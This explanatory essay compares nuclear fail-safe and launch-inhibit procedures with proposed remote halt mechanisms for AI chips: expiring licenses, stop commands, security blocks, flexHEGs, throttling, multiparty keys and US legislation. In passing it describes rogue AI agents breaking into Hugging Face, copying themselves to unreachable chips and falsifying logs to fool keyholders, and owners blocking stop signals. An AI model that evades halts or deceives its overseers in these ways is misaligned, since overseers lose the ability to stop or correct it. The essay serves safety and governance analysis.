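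The Air Force's solution was a procedure called "Fail Safe". Before takeoff, crews were told to turn back at a certain point on their route unless they had received a "go" word. Commanders could therefore launch the bombers before they knew whether the attack was real. The chief of staff told the Joint Chiefs that on March 1, 1958, he had instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically in a defense emergency. SAC later renamed the procedure "positive control".

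Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* explains that the turning point varied with every mission. SAC expected to identify a false alarm and recall the bombers long before they reached that point. A crew ordered to proceed still had to check the order with its base and complete several other cross-checks.

Bomber crews were to turn back unless they heard the "go" word, so that a radio failure would not lead them to attack by mistake. In the U.S. Air Force's tests, the word reached 95 percent of the aircraft. In a real war, the other 5 percent would have gone home, weakening the attack slightly. If crews had instead flown on to their targets unless recalled, and the recall had also reached 95 percent of them, five of every hundred bombers would have attacked the Soviet Union after a false alarm.

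From September to December 1958, SAC tried keeping some bombers in the air all the time. In this operation, called "Head Start", nuclear-armed B-52s from a base in Maine flew a circuit over Canada and Greenland. According to the National Security Archive, the crews received regular radio messages that needed no answer, and a different form of the same message would have committed them to combat. The regular messages presumably helped crews notice a broken radio, although they would have stayed on their circuit whether or not they noticed.

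The Air Force's memo understates the risk of launching the bombers on a false alarm, which it claims would not carry "the slightest risk". Soviet commanders who detected the bombers couldn't have known that they would turn back. The procedure also gave an enemy a reason to jam the radios, since bombers that never received the "go" word would return home. Stopping by default therefore works well only if genuine orders to proceed arrive reliably, which is why the Air Force wanted to raise the 95 percent figure. AI chips that ran only on renewable licenses would have the same weakness, because anyone who blocked the renewals could cause a false halt.

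### How one missile crew can stop another

Missiles couldn't use this procedure. The 1958 memo argued that the Air Force "most certainly would not want to launch" missiles on an uncertain radar warning, because they "could not be turned back". Once a Minuteman missile leaves its silo, nobody on the ground can change its guidance, which also keeps an enemy from interfering with it. The launch can be stopped only before the missile leaves, and other missile crews can do that.

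Launching a squadron's missiles normally takes votes from two crews, but a single vote can also launch them after a delay, in case an attack leaves only one crew able to act. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) set a minimum delay of 30 minutes to give other control centers time to notice the vote and inhibit the launch. An earlier edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996), required at least six hours for one version of the Minuteman system and 30 minutes for the others.

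A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command to unlock or launch a missile must begin to inhibit it immediately. Current rules normally require that at least two control centers in each squadron can monitor and inhibit every missile, so that a rogue crew can't be the only one with control. A prompt launch therefore takes two crews, or four officers, while one crew of two can block a launch vote from a single crew.

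This power has limits, because otherwise one mistaken or disloyal crew could block a genuine order. Several control centers can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the launch procedure. A second vote also removes the delay. According to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the crew of Delta One, a former control center, would have completed its mission in less than five minutes. The other crews would therefore have at least half an hour to stop one rogue crew but hardly any time to stop two. Rogue crews would also need the unlocking codes.

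Several other rules favor stopping over launching. If a crew could launch a missile that no other center could monitor and inhibit, or if a missile can no longer respond to an inhibit command, someone must normally go to the silo and make the missile safe by hand. One way is to turn a safety control switch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) explains that this switch opens a circuit so that a launch command can't ignite the first-stage motor. Maintenance workers use it to protect themselves whenever they enter a silo, and the organization proposes turning it in every silo to take the whole force off high alert.

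Under the 1996 rules, when only one control center was left in charge of a group of missiles, it had to erase its launch codes, except at times of heightened readiness, but kept the code for inhibiting a launch. The Air Force thus separated the power to stop a launch from the power to start one, and trusted a single crew only with the power to stop. Kimball finds that the software rules also make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one.

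Silence has a different effect on missiles than it had on bombers. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* quotes a report saying that crews must answer a prompt from the weapon system every six hours. If they don't respond within ten minutes, the missiles begin to accept launch commands from an aircraft. The missiles don't launch by themselves, but more people can then launch them. The designers had to allow for an attack that killed the crews. If silence had locked the missiles, the enemy would have had another reason to attack the control centers.

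Inhibit commands also depend on working communications. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a fault in a squadron of 50 missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate it, which is longer than the shortest delay allowed after a single vote. An Air Force spokesman said other safety and control systems remained available and that there was never any danger of an unauthorized launch. If he was right, the backup systems mattered more than how quickly the crews found the fault.

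### A destruct command for missiles in flight

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union fit their nuclear missiles with "destructive action links", which would destroy a missile after launch on receiving a coded signal. He pointed out that both countries had already agreed in 1971 to make every effort "to render harmless or destroy" any nuclear weapon they launched by accident or without authorization. Nearly two decades later, the United States still had no way of doing this to a missile in flight, and Frankel could not find any official study of the idea.

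In Frankel's system, early-warning satellites or sensors near the silos would detect the launch and alert a control center. Only people with the authority to order a launch could declare one unauthorized. If the president had delegated that authority, the authority to destroy a missile would go with it. At lower levels, different people would handle launching and destroying missiles, so a rogue crew couldn't also control the means of stopping its missile. The control center would send the destruct signal through satellites. Frankel calculated that a transmitter of about 12 watts would be powerful enough, even from an orbit 42,000 kilometers from the center of the Earth.

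The simplest and cheapest response to the signal would be for the warhead to disarm itself. But the country under threat couldn't see that this had happened, and might retaliate before the harmless warhead landed. Destroying the missile while its engines were still burning would be more convincing, and test missiles already carried the equipment to do it. However, the engines might burn out before officials could detect the launch and decide what to do.

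Frankel therefore also wanted to be able to destroy the warhead in space. The launching country could fake a conventional explosion and leave the warhead intact, so he preferred a very small nuclear explosion near the highest point of the flight, which the target country could confirm by detecting its X-rays. The control center would also tell the target country where the missile was so that it could watch.

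The destruct code would be a random 32-digit binary number, one of about 4.3 billion possibilities, stored in the missile and at the control center. If the missile accepted 100 tries, an enemy would have about a one-in-43-million chance of guessing the code. Frankel's more cautious estimate was much less than one in a million. The missile could also accept the code for only a short time, and operators could change the code from time to time.

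These odds don't apply to an enemy who steals the code. Frankel suggested storing codes for different groups of missiles at separate, protected sites, so that one theft would expose only part of the force. Operators could also split each code into n parts, any k of which would be enough to reconstruct it. McGeorge Bundy, the former adviser to Kennedy, had told Frankel that the President would want to be told there was no risk, but Frankel admitted that nothing could guarantee that espionage would fail.

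To offer that assurance, Frankel added a second code that would permanently turn off the destruct device. Commanders would leave the device on in peacetime and in a crisis, when an unauthorized launch was the main concern. Once they had made an irreversible decision to attack, they could send the disable code, even before the launch order, and a stolen destruct code would become useless. This largely answers the worry about theft, as long as the disable code arrives before the enemy uses the stolen one, but it might not arrive in time if a surprise attack has damaged communications. An insider who stole the disable code could also make an unauthorized launch impossible to stop, but that would be no worse than having no destruct device.

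### Why only test missiles carry the device

Test ranges already used the basic technology, which lets a safety officer blow up a missile that flies off course. Frankel notes that one officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II during its third test, and that another destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle exploded.

SAC refused to put such a device on its operational missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who attributes the refusal to fear that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, objected to any recall or self-destruct mechanism because knowledgeable enemy agents might use it to "dud" the weapon. The retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted objected that the device would make their missiles more complicated and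 less reliable, but they tended to prefer it to a permissive action link (PAL) because the device wouldn't prevent a captain from firing.

A false destruct order on a test range destroys one missile, and an enemy gains little by sending it. In a war, the same order could save an enemy city, and enough stolen codes could save a whole country from retaliation. Spies would also have decades to target the device, although the United States might never need it. Frankel's separate codes make the destruction of the entire force much less likely than SAC feared, but he couldn't eliminate the risk, and SAC had little reason to accept any added risk to its main mission.

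A remote halt for AI chips would be a target for the same reason, and the more chips a single secret key could stop, the more an attacker would gain by stealing it. Separate keys for different groups of chips would limit the damage from a theft, as Frankel's separate codes would have done, but an authorized halt of all the chips would then need more signatures.

A way to stop missiles could also encourage leaders to launch them sooner. Frankel estimated that the destruct command would give leaders about 20 more minutes to check a warning after launching. He thought this would make a threat to launch on warning more credible and therefore a better deterrent, but acknowledged the argument that a president might use it to "play chicken". The 1958 bomber procedure also allowed an early start, but a bomber that lost contact returned home, whereas a missile that failed to receive the destruct command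 would continue to its target. Even if the command worked, the enemy might have launched its own missiles during the 20 minutes.

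## How could AI chips be stopped remotely?

Designers of a hardware halt also have to decide whether a chip keeps running when no message arrives. In a license design, an AI chip runs only while it holds a recent signed permission, and the authority stops the chip by not renewing that permission. In a stop-command design, the chip runs until it receives a valid signed order to stop.

The stop command seems better suited to an emergency because it could take effect within seconds and the chip would need no contact with the authority until then, but it works only if it reaches the chip. Petrie argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. He therefore proposes a "deadman's switch", which halts a chip when its permissions stop coming. Petrie, Aarne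 and colleagues add in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that an owner controls what information reaches a chip, and so could block a stop signal even if the authority knew exactly where the chip was. They consider withholding renewal of a chip's permissions the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

Both arguments are about owners who don't want to stop, such as smugglers or companies defying a government. An operator that had lost control of its own AI agents would want to stop them, and a stop command could serve it well as long as the agents hadn't taken over the equipment that delivers the command. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, which has more to do with theft and smuggling than with runaway software. He does mention one kind of emergency, in which a developer discovers that a common way of building AI produces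 dangerous systems.

The same problem can have opposite effects in the two designs:

| Problem | License design | Stop-command design |
|---|---|---|
| Messages don't get through | False halt when licenses run out | Missed halt |
| The authority loses its secret key | All chips eventually stop | Nobody can order a halt |
| The wrong person gets the key | That person can keep chips running | That person can stop chips |

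With a license design, losing every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key.

### Petrie's security blocks

Petrie would build thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, into every accelerator. Each block would control a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data one way or another. It would get permission to do this job in five steps:

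1. The block generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The chip sends the number to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs the number with its secret key. The result is a license.
4. The block checks the signature, using a public key built into its circuits.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.

The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it performs and stops working when the allowance reaches zero. The chip can no longer compute correctly once its blocks stop.

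Each license works with only one random number, so an old license can't renew a block's allowance. The authorizer doesn't need a direct connection to the chip. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, and suggests that people could carry the numbers and licenses on storage devices in an emergency.

The allowance is a number of operations, so a license that lasted a busy chip 12 hours would last 24 hours if the chip worked half as hard. The allowance also starts at zero whenever someone switches the chip on, so a stolen chip would lose its permission as soon as the thief unplugged it. If officials cut a data center's power, its chips would need new licenses before they could work again. But a data center that accidentally lost both its power and its network connection couldn't use its chips if only the power came back.

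The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, equal to 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip. Fitting them into the layout could still complicate the design, and a flaw in the blocks could stop authorized chips from running. Operators who keep a data center disconnected for security might also object to sending any data out.

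In a footnote, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses a day for every block. The authorizer would therefore have to sign 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. (Petrie's five-year total of 36 trillion licenses is ten times too high on these assumptions, but the error doesn't weaken the design.) No committee could approve licenses individually at this rate, so computers would have to sign them automatically, and people would decide only when to stop the signing. The signing system would also have to work every day, whereas the key for a stop command could stay in a safe until an emergency.

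### How long the last license lasts

If the authorizer halts chips by no longer signing licenses, each chip keeps running until its current license expires. If each license lasts for a time *T*, and chips renew on expiry at evenly staggered times, then the time left on the licenses when signing stops is spread evenly between zero and *T*. The average chip therefore stops after *T*/2 and the last one after *T*. The fraction still running after a time *t* is 1 − *t*/*T*.

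| License lasts | Chips stopped after 1 hour | Average time to stop | Last chip stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | All | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 12 hours | 8 percent | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 3 days | 1 percent | 36 hours | 3 days |

Petrie's two licenses a day match the 12-hour row, but he also suggests in the same paper that licenses should last long enough, for example days, for people to restore a broken connection.

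The length of the license could determine whether a halt comes in time. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the chips had been running on 12-hour licenses and someone had withheld renewals at the first alert, all of them would have stopped before the break-in. With three-day licenses, two-thirds of the chips would still have been running a day after the alert.

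Shorter licenses make network failures more dangerous, because a chip stops when its license expires, whether the authorizer has refused to sign or a cable has broken. If chips renew only at the last moment, even a brief failure stops the ones that are due. They could instead renew early, every R hours, with R shorter than T. If each renewal restores the full T hours, every chip always has at least T − R hours left and can survive a network failure of that length. But in an emergency, no chip would stop until T − R hours had passed, and the average time to stop would rise to T − R/2. For example, with 12-hour licenses renewed every 6 hours, every chip could survive a 6-hour failure, but chips would take 9 hours on average to stop in an emergency.

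If every chip is sure to survive a signing service failure of a given length, a halt can't stop any chip in less than that time. The authority therefore can't make a halt faster without making the chips more vulnerable to failures. To stop every chip within half an hour, it would need half-hour licenses, which at Petrie's scale means 48 billion signatures a day. A failure of the signing service lasting more than half an hour would then stop every licensed chip.

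An authority could reduce the conflict by using both designs. A stop command would quickly halt the chips it could reach, and expiring licenses would eventually halt the rest, so the licenses could last for days. But using both would create two separate ways to cause a false halt.

### Firmware licenses and guarantee processors

Security blocks would work only in new chips. Petrie earlier proposed putting the license check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. He calls this the fastest way to deploy an off switch because it would use security hardware already in chips, but it would be easier to physically tamper with than security blocks.

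The research institute RAND has described a related scheme called "offline licensing". A chip whose license expired would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). RAND noted the similarity to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls which features of an Intel processor a customer can use. But Intel's customers have reason to cooperate because they want the extra features, whereas an emergency halt might have to work even if the chip's owner resisted.

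In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed "operating licenses", without which AI chips would not run. According to Axios, CNAS thought existing versions of the technology needed hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also wanted the countries with access to such chips to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip would have the mechanism. Otherwise, a developer who feared a halt could buy chips without it.

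Petrie and colleagues build on operating licenses in their design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chip and the outside world. Because this processor could monitor what the chip was doing, an authority could require a license only for certain work, such as very large training runs. It could also require a license for any use, so that withholding the license would stop the chip from running.

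The guarantee processor could also block a chip that didn't install a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. If a halt relied only on withholding updates, and chips updated at staggered times, the average chip would keep running for about six weeks. The people in charge could shorten the interval, but only before the emergency.

A flexHEG chip without a license could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that always allows some computing, such as work on small clusters or with particular models that authorities have signed as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because it limits how much an authority can take away from a chip's owner. It would also make a false halt less damaging. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open for as long as the chips lasted.

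The enclosure could also permanently disable a chip if someone tampered with it. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An operator could recover from a false halt by getting new licenses, but could not restore thousands of permanently disabled chips.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose restricting a chip's memory system while the chip is running, to slow AI models without disabling the chip. They argue that a full shutdown suits a threat that is certain and severe, but that many threats will be neither. A shutdown also interrupts harmless work on the same chip.

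Researchers tested ways of slowing AI chips on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older data center chip. Cutting a single resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 percent. Shrinking the cache, which keeps frequently used data close at hand, greatly slowed the model's processing of a prompt but had almost no effect on writing the answer. Making the cache respond more slowly mainly slowed the writing of the answer. An operator would therefore need more than one of these controls to slow both stages. Performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles of a change, a small fraction of a second.

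Throttling would let an operator act on weaker evidence, because a false alarm would slow the chip's work instead of stopping it. Throttling would also give people more time to investigate. But a dangerous model running at a fifth of its normal speed could still finish its task in five times as long, or in roughly the same time if it could spread the work over five times as many chips.

The chip would still have to receive and verify an order to slow down sent from outside, and Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI model or a hostile person might try to block it. A designer could avoid this by making the throttle take effect when a license expired, as in RAND's scheme.

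### What exists in shipped chips

Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms into four groups, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Embedded off switches and flexHEGs are in the third group, "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement has the same technical rating, but Ansari considers it politically speculative because many countries would refuse to give anyone that power over their chips. The multiparty control that Sastry and colleagues compared to permissive action links (PALs) is also speculative and has no prototype.

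Ansari based these ratings on published papers, not tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. A chipmaker might have made more progress than it has published. The ratings date from April 2026, before the throttling design appeared, but that design exists only in simulation.

Nvidia's H100, which is already on sale, has some of the functions needed to stop a chip remotely. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture, and the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can also prove its identity to another computer and count its own operations. A licensing scheme could build on all of these functions, although none of them halts the chip. Ansari warns that Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

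Nvidia has also released software called Fleet Intelligence, which reports where chips are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as a program that runs on a data center's servers, reads operating data and sends it to Nvidia. Because the program can only read this data, it could inform a decision to halt chips but could not halt them.

| Mechanism | Status | What it can do |
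|---|---|---|
| Security functions of the H100 | In shipped chips | Check firmware and prove the chip's identity |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use | Report on chips, but not stop them |
| Firmware licensing | Proposal that could use existing hardware | Stop or slow a chip |
| Petrie's security blocks | Proposal | Stop a chip |
| FlexHEGs | Proposal | Block certain work or stop a chip |
| Throttling | Simulation | Slow a chip |

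Cloud providers can suspend a customer's account, which is the closest thing to a stop command in everyday use. This needs no special hardware, but it depends on the provider's cooperation and doesn't cover chips that developers run themselves.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine licensing with limits on the computing power used for training. They concede that some of its mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready.

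The CNAS report, as Ansari cites it, estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take four more years. Even on the faster schedule, a company that started at the end of 2026 would finish in the middle of 2032.

The four-year deployment period looks plausible if chip production keeps growing fast. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, chips in use at the start would provide less than 4 percent of the total after four years. But those older chips would be the obvious choice for anyone who wanted to avoid a halt.

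### Nvidia's objection and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia opposes kill switches. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them into chips would create a permanent flaw that hackers and other hostile actors could exploit. The company also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off.

The security argument is somewhat persuasive against every design here. Petrie's blocks store no secret that would help someone forge a license, but whoever controls the signing system can still stop all the chips. His design therefore moves much of the risk from the chip to the authorizer. Regional keys and shared control could reduce that risk, but customers would still have to trust the keyholders.

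Nvidia's position on tracking chips has changed more than its position on stopping them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 data center chips. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't address the objection to a kill switch.

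According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an earlier version of the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, would have required location tracking. It would also have had the Commerce Department assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, including a kill switch or a way to reduce performance.

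The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved a lighter version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this version did not require location tracking or a remote shutdown function.

The amendment to the annual defense bill that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June was more explicit. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) states that nothing in the measure directs the commerce secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". It also doesn't direct the secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

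Strictly read, this wording removes any duty to require a kill switch but doesn't forbid one. The same text would let the secretary require "enhanced" security mechanisms later. A future secretary might try to use that power to require a shutdown function, but couldn't claim that Congress had asked for it. Such a rule would also cover only chips abroad, not the US data centers that an American regulator could most easily inspect.

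By November, the Senate's version of the defense bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put it in the final bill. Eastland reports that the act was set to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law. Neither the June text nor Eastland's account of the final version includes a shutdown requirement.

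### A license as a lock, a stop command as an order

A license plays the same role as a PAL's code, but it expires, whereas an unlocked PAL doesn't relock by itself. This makes the license more like the bombers' "go" word, since silence leads to a stop in both cases. But a bomber crew needed the word only once, while a chip on 12-hour licenses would need permission more than 700 times a year, and a long enough communications failure at any time would stop it.

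Like an emergency action message to a missile crew, a stop command would work only if it arrived, so it would need backup routes. Missile crews listen for their orders, but the owner of a smuggled chip would do everything possible to block a stop command, and backup routes alone wouldn't be enough to get it through.

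## How many people should have to agree to a halt?

Choosing between a stop command and an expiring license does not determine who should decide to stop the chips. If more people have to agree, a false halt becomes less likely, but a necessary halt may come too late or not at all. The right number depends on how much worse one error would be than the other.

### The cost of each error

Suppose an alarm suggests that AI agents are out of control, and the probability that the emergency is real is *p*. Let C_false be the extra cost of halting the chips when there is no emergency, compared with leaving them running. Let C_miss be the extra cost of leaving them running in a real emergency, compared with halting them. Ordering a halt then risks an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and doing nothing risks *p* × C_miss. Halting is the better choice when doing nothing risks more, which is when

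*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

For example, suppose a halt always does 1 unit of damage through lost work but prevents 100 units of damage in a real emergency. A false halt does 1 unit of damage, and a missed halt does 99 units more than halting would have. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent.

If an authority halted the chips whenever the probability of an emergency just passed 1 percent, about 99 of every 100 halts would be false. Halting would still do less expected harm than waiting, because one missed emergency would do as much harm as 99 false halts. But data center operators might lose patience long before the hundredth halt and look for chips that nobody could stop. C_false should include that risk too.

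Launching nuclear weapons on an uncertain warning differs from halting chips because a mistaken launch would do more harm than a failure to act. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If the United States failed to launch during a real attack, it could lose the missiles in its silos, but the incoming warheads would land either way, and its submarines could still retaliate. If a false launch were 99 times worse than a missed one, the president would need to be 99 percent sure of the attack before launching. Supporters of launch on warning would say waiting is more dangerous than this, because an attack might also destroy the means of ordering retaliation. Even if a false launch were only nine times worse, the president would need to be 90 percent sure.

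The threshold for a halt rises if hospitals or power systems depend on the chips. Suppose any halt would then do 10 units of harm instead of 1. A false halt would do 10 units of needless harm. A missed halt would do only 90 units more harm than halting, because the hospitals would lose service in a real emergency too. The threshold would then be 10 percent. It would also rise if a halt could prevent little of the damage, for example because the agents had already copied themselves to chips the authority couldn't reach.

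Even a 1 percent threshold can be hard to meet when emergencies are rare. Suppose a real emergency occurs on one day in 10,000, and a monitor raises the alarm on 90 percent of those days but also on 1 percent of ordinary days. Each alarm would have only a 0.9 percent chance of being genuine, just short of the threshold. If a second monitor were equally good and made its errors independently, an alarm from both on the same day would have about a 45 percent chance of being genuine. That would easily justify a halt, even one that affected hospitals, but would not justify a nuclear launch.

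### Five people with a stop command

Suppose five people hold keys to a stop command. In a real emergency, each has a 90 percent chance of being reachable in time, and everyone reachable signs. In a false alarm, each has a 1 percent chance of being deceived into signing. For now, assume these chances are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance of enough signatures in a real emergency | Chance of a false halt in a false alarm |
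|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1 percent | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9 percent | 5 in 100 million |
| 5 of 5 | 59 percent | 1 in 10 billion |

The arithmetic is the same as for the missile crews' votes. A command that needs two of five holders fails in only about 0.05 percent of real emergencies. If it needs four of five, two missing holders are enough to block it, and the chance of failure rises to 8.1 percent.

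The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of failure does and on how many alarms are genuine. If one alarm in 100 is genuine and a missed halt does 99 times as much harm as a false one, the two failure rates carry equal weight. Their sum is about 0.14 percent for the 2-of-5 rule, 0.86 percent for 3-of-5, 4.9 percent for 1-of-5 and 8.1 percent for 4-of-5. In the hospital example, where a missed halt does only nine times as much harm as a false one, 3-of-5 becomes slightly better than 2-of-5.

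A single keyholder would miss more real emergencies and fall for more false alarms than a group of five in which any two can order a halt. One person would be out of reach in 10 percent of real emergencies and would fall for 1 percent of false alarms. The group does better partly because its members can substitute for each other.

### When everyone sees the same evidence

The very small chances of a false halt in the table are correct only if the keyholders make mistakes independently, which is as doubtful here as it is for missile crews. The five keyholders would probably look at the same logs and hear the same briefing.

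Suppose each keyholder still has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but half of that chance comes from shared evidence that deceives all five at once. A false alarm then has at least a 0.5 percent chance of causing a false halt, however many signatures the rule requires. For the 4-of-5 rule, this is about 100,000 times the figure in the table. For the 2-of-5 rule, the chance is only slightly higher, at about 0.52 percent. Requiring four signatures instead of two would add almost no protection against a false halt, but would still make the command much more likely to fail in a real emergency.

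Satellite data helped officers recognize the false alarm of November 1979 because it was a separate source of information. More officers looking at the same screens wouldn't have helped. Keyholders for AI chips could likewise draw on separate sources, such as the developer's logs, reports from the victim of an attack, and a data center's network records. An intruder, or an AI system with access to the developer's logs, would then have to falsify several kinds of evidence.

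The chances of reaching each person aren't independent either. If all five relied on one messaging service, a single outage could make them all unreachable, and then even a 1-of-5 rule wouldn't help. An adversary could cause that outage on purpose.

### License renewals reverse the count

Ansari compares multiparty control of training runs to the nuclear two-person rule. Requiring two people to approve a stop command lets either one keep the chips running by refusing, whereas requiring both to approve license renewals lets either one stop the chips.

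If a renewal needs *k* of *n* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the chips, so a 4-of-5 rule lets any two people order a halt. Not responding has the same effect as refusing. With the same 90 percent chance of reaching each person, 8.1 percent of renewal rounds would fail by accident. At two rounds a day, the chips would lose their licenses about every six days.

Under a 2-of-5 renewal rule, the chips would stop by accident only about once in three years, but stopping them deliberately would require four of the five holders to refuse renewal. Requiring more signatures protects against false halts in a stop-command design and against missed halts in a license design, so a committee that switched designs but kept its voting rule would be guarding against the wrong error.

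Automatic signing would prevent most accidental halts, and Petrie's design would need so many licenses that computers would have to sign them. If each of five holders ran a signing server that was available 99.9 percent of the time, and the servers failed independently, a 4-of-5 renewal would fail about once in 100,000 rounds, or once in 137 years at two rounds a day. The holders would act only to switch their servers off, and any two could halt the chips by doing so. The system would then work like a 2-of-5 stop command, except that the chips would stop only as their licenses ran out.

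These renewals would also be easier to attack than a stop command. An attacker could cause a false halt by keeping two servers offline until the licenses expired, whereas a false stop command would require two valid signatures.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, address the same problem between countries. Their "approvers" would be major states or blocs that jointly set rules for AI chips, delivered in the regular firmware updates that a flexHEG chip needs to keep running. New rules would need every approver's signature, which would protect each approver from rules written against its interests.

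If keeping the current rules also required every signature, any one approver could threaten to shut down everybody's chips. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if that approver had found a way around the locks on its own chips. They would therefore let fewer approvers, perhaps one or a majority, extend the current rules.

Requiring one signature and requiring a majority both have risks. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones in some of its own data centers. If an extension needed a majority and there were only three blocs, two could together threaten the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest some partial remedies, such as a signing device that numbers everything it signs, so that an approver can't issue two conflicting updates.

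They also consider replacing unanimity with a *k*-of-*n* vote on new rules. A state would then need *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block a rule by itself (they say *n* − *k*, which is one too few). Major states would probably insist on having that many votes, because otherwise the others could pass a rule that slowed a kind of chip used mainly by one rival.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an option in which *k* of *n* parties would have to approve inaction as well as action (an update "or lack of update"), so that no single party could impose excessive restrictions.

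Another possibility is to accept the veto but limit what it can stop. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it might apply only to chips used for AI research and development. Chips that run finished models, particularly in critical systems, could fall back on a baseline ruleset that prevents research but allows ordinary use. Because a false halt would then do less harm, the approvers could act on weaker evidence. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a baseline ruleset would be technically very difficult to build into early versions.

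### One secretary's decision

The main proposal in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), would leave the decision to one person. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom could veto it.

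The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off its users or shut it down completely. The secretary could order any of these steps, as long as the response was proportionate to the incident.

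According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out an order under the bill, and the government would have no direct access to its servers. The bill covers developers' systems and doesn't require changes to chips. If rogue agents copied a model to another company's data center, an order to the developer wouldn't stop those copies, but a hardware halt could if the chips there had the mechanism.

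A company that ignored an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For the smallest company covered, 25 days of maximum penalties would equal a year's revenue from the system. The threat should persuade most companies to comply, but if one refuses, it cannot force a halt within the first hour.

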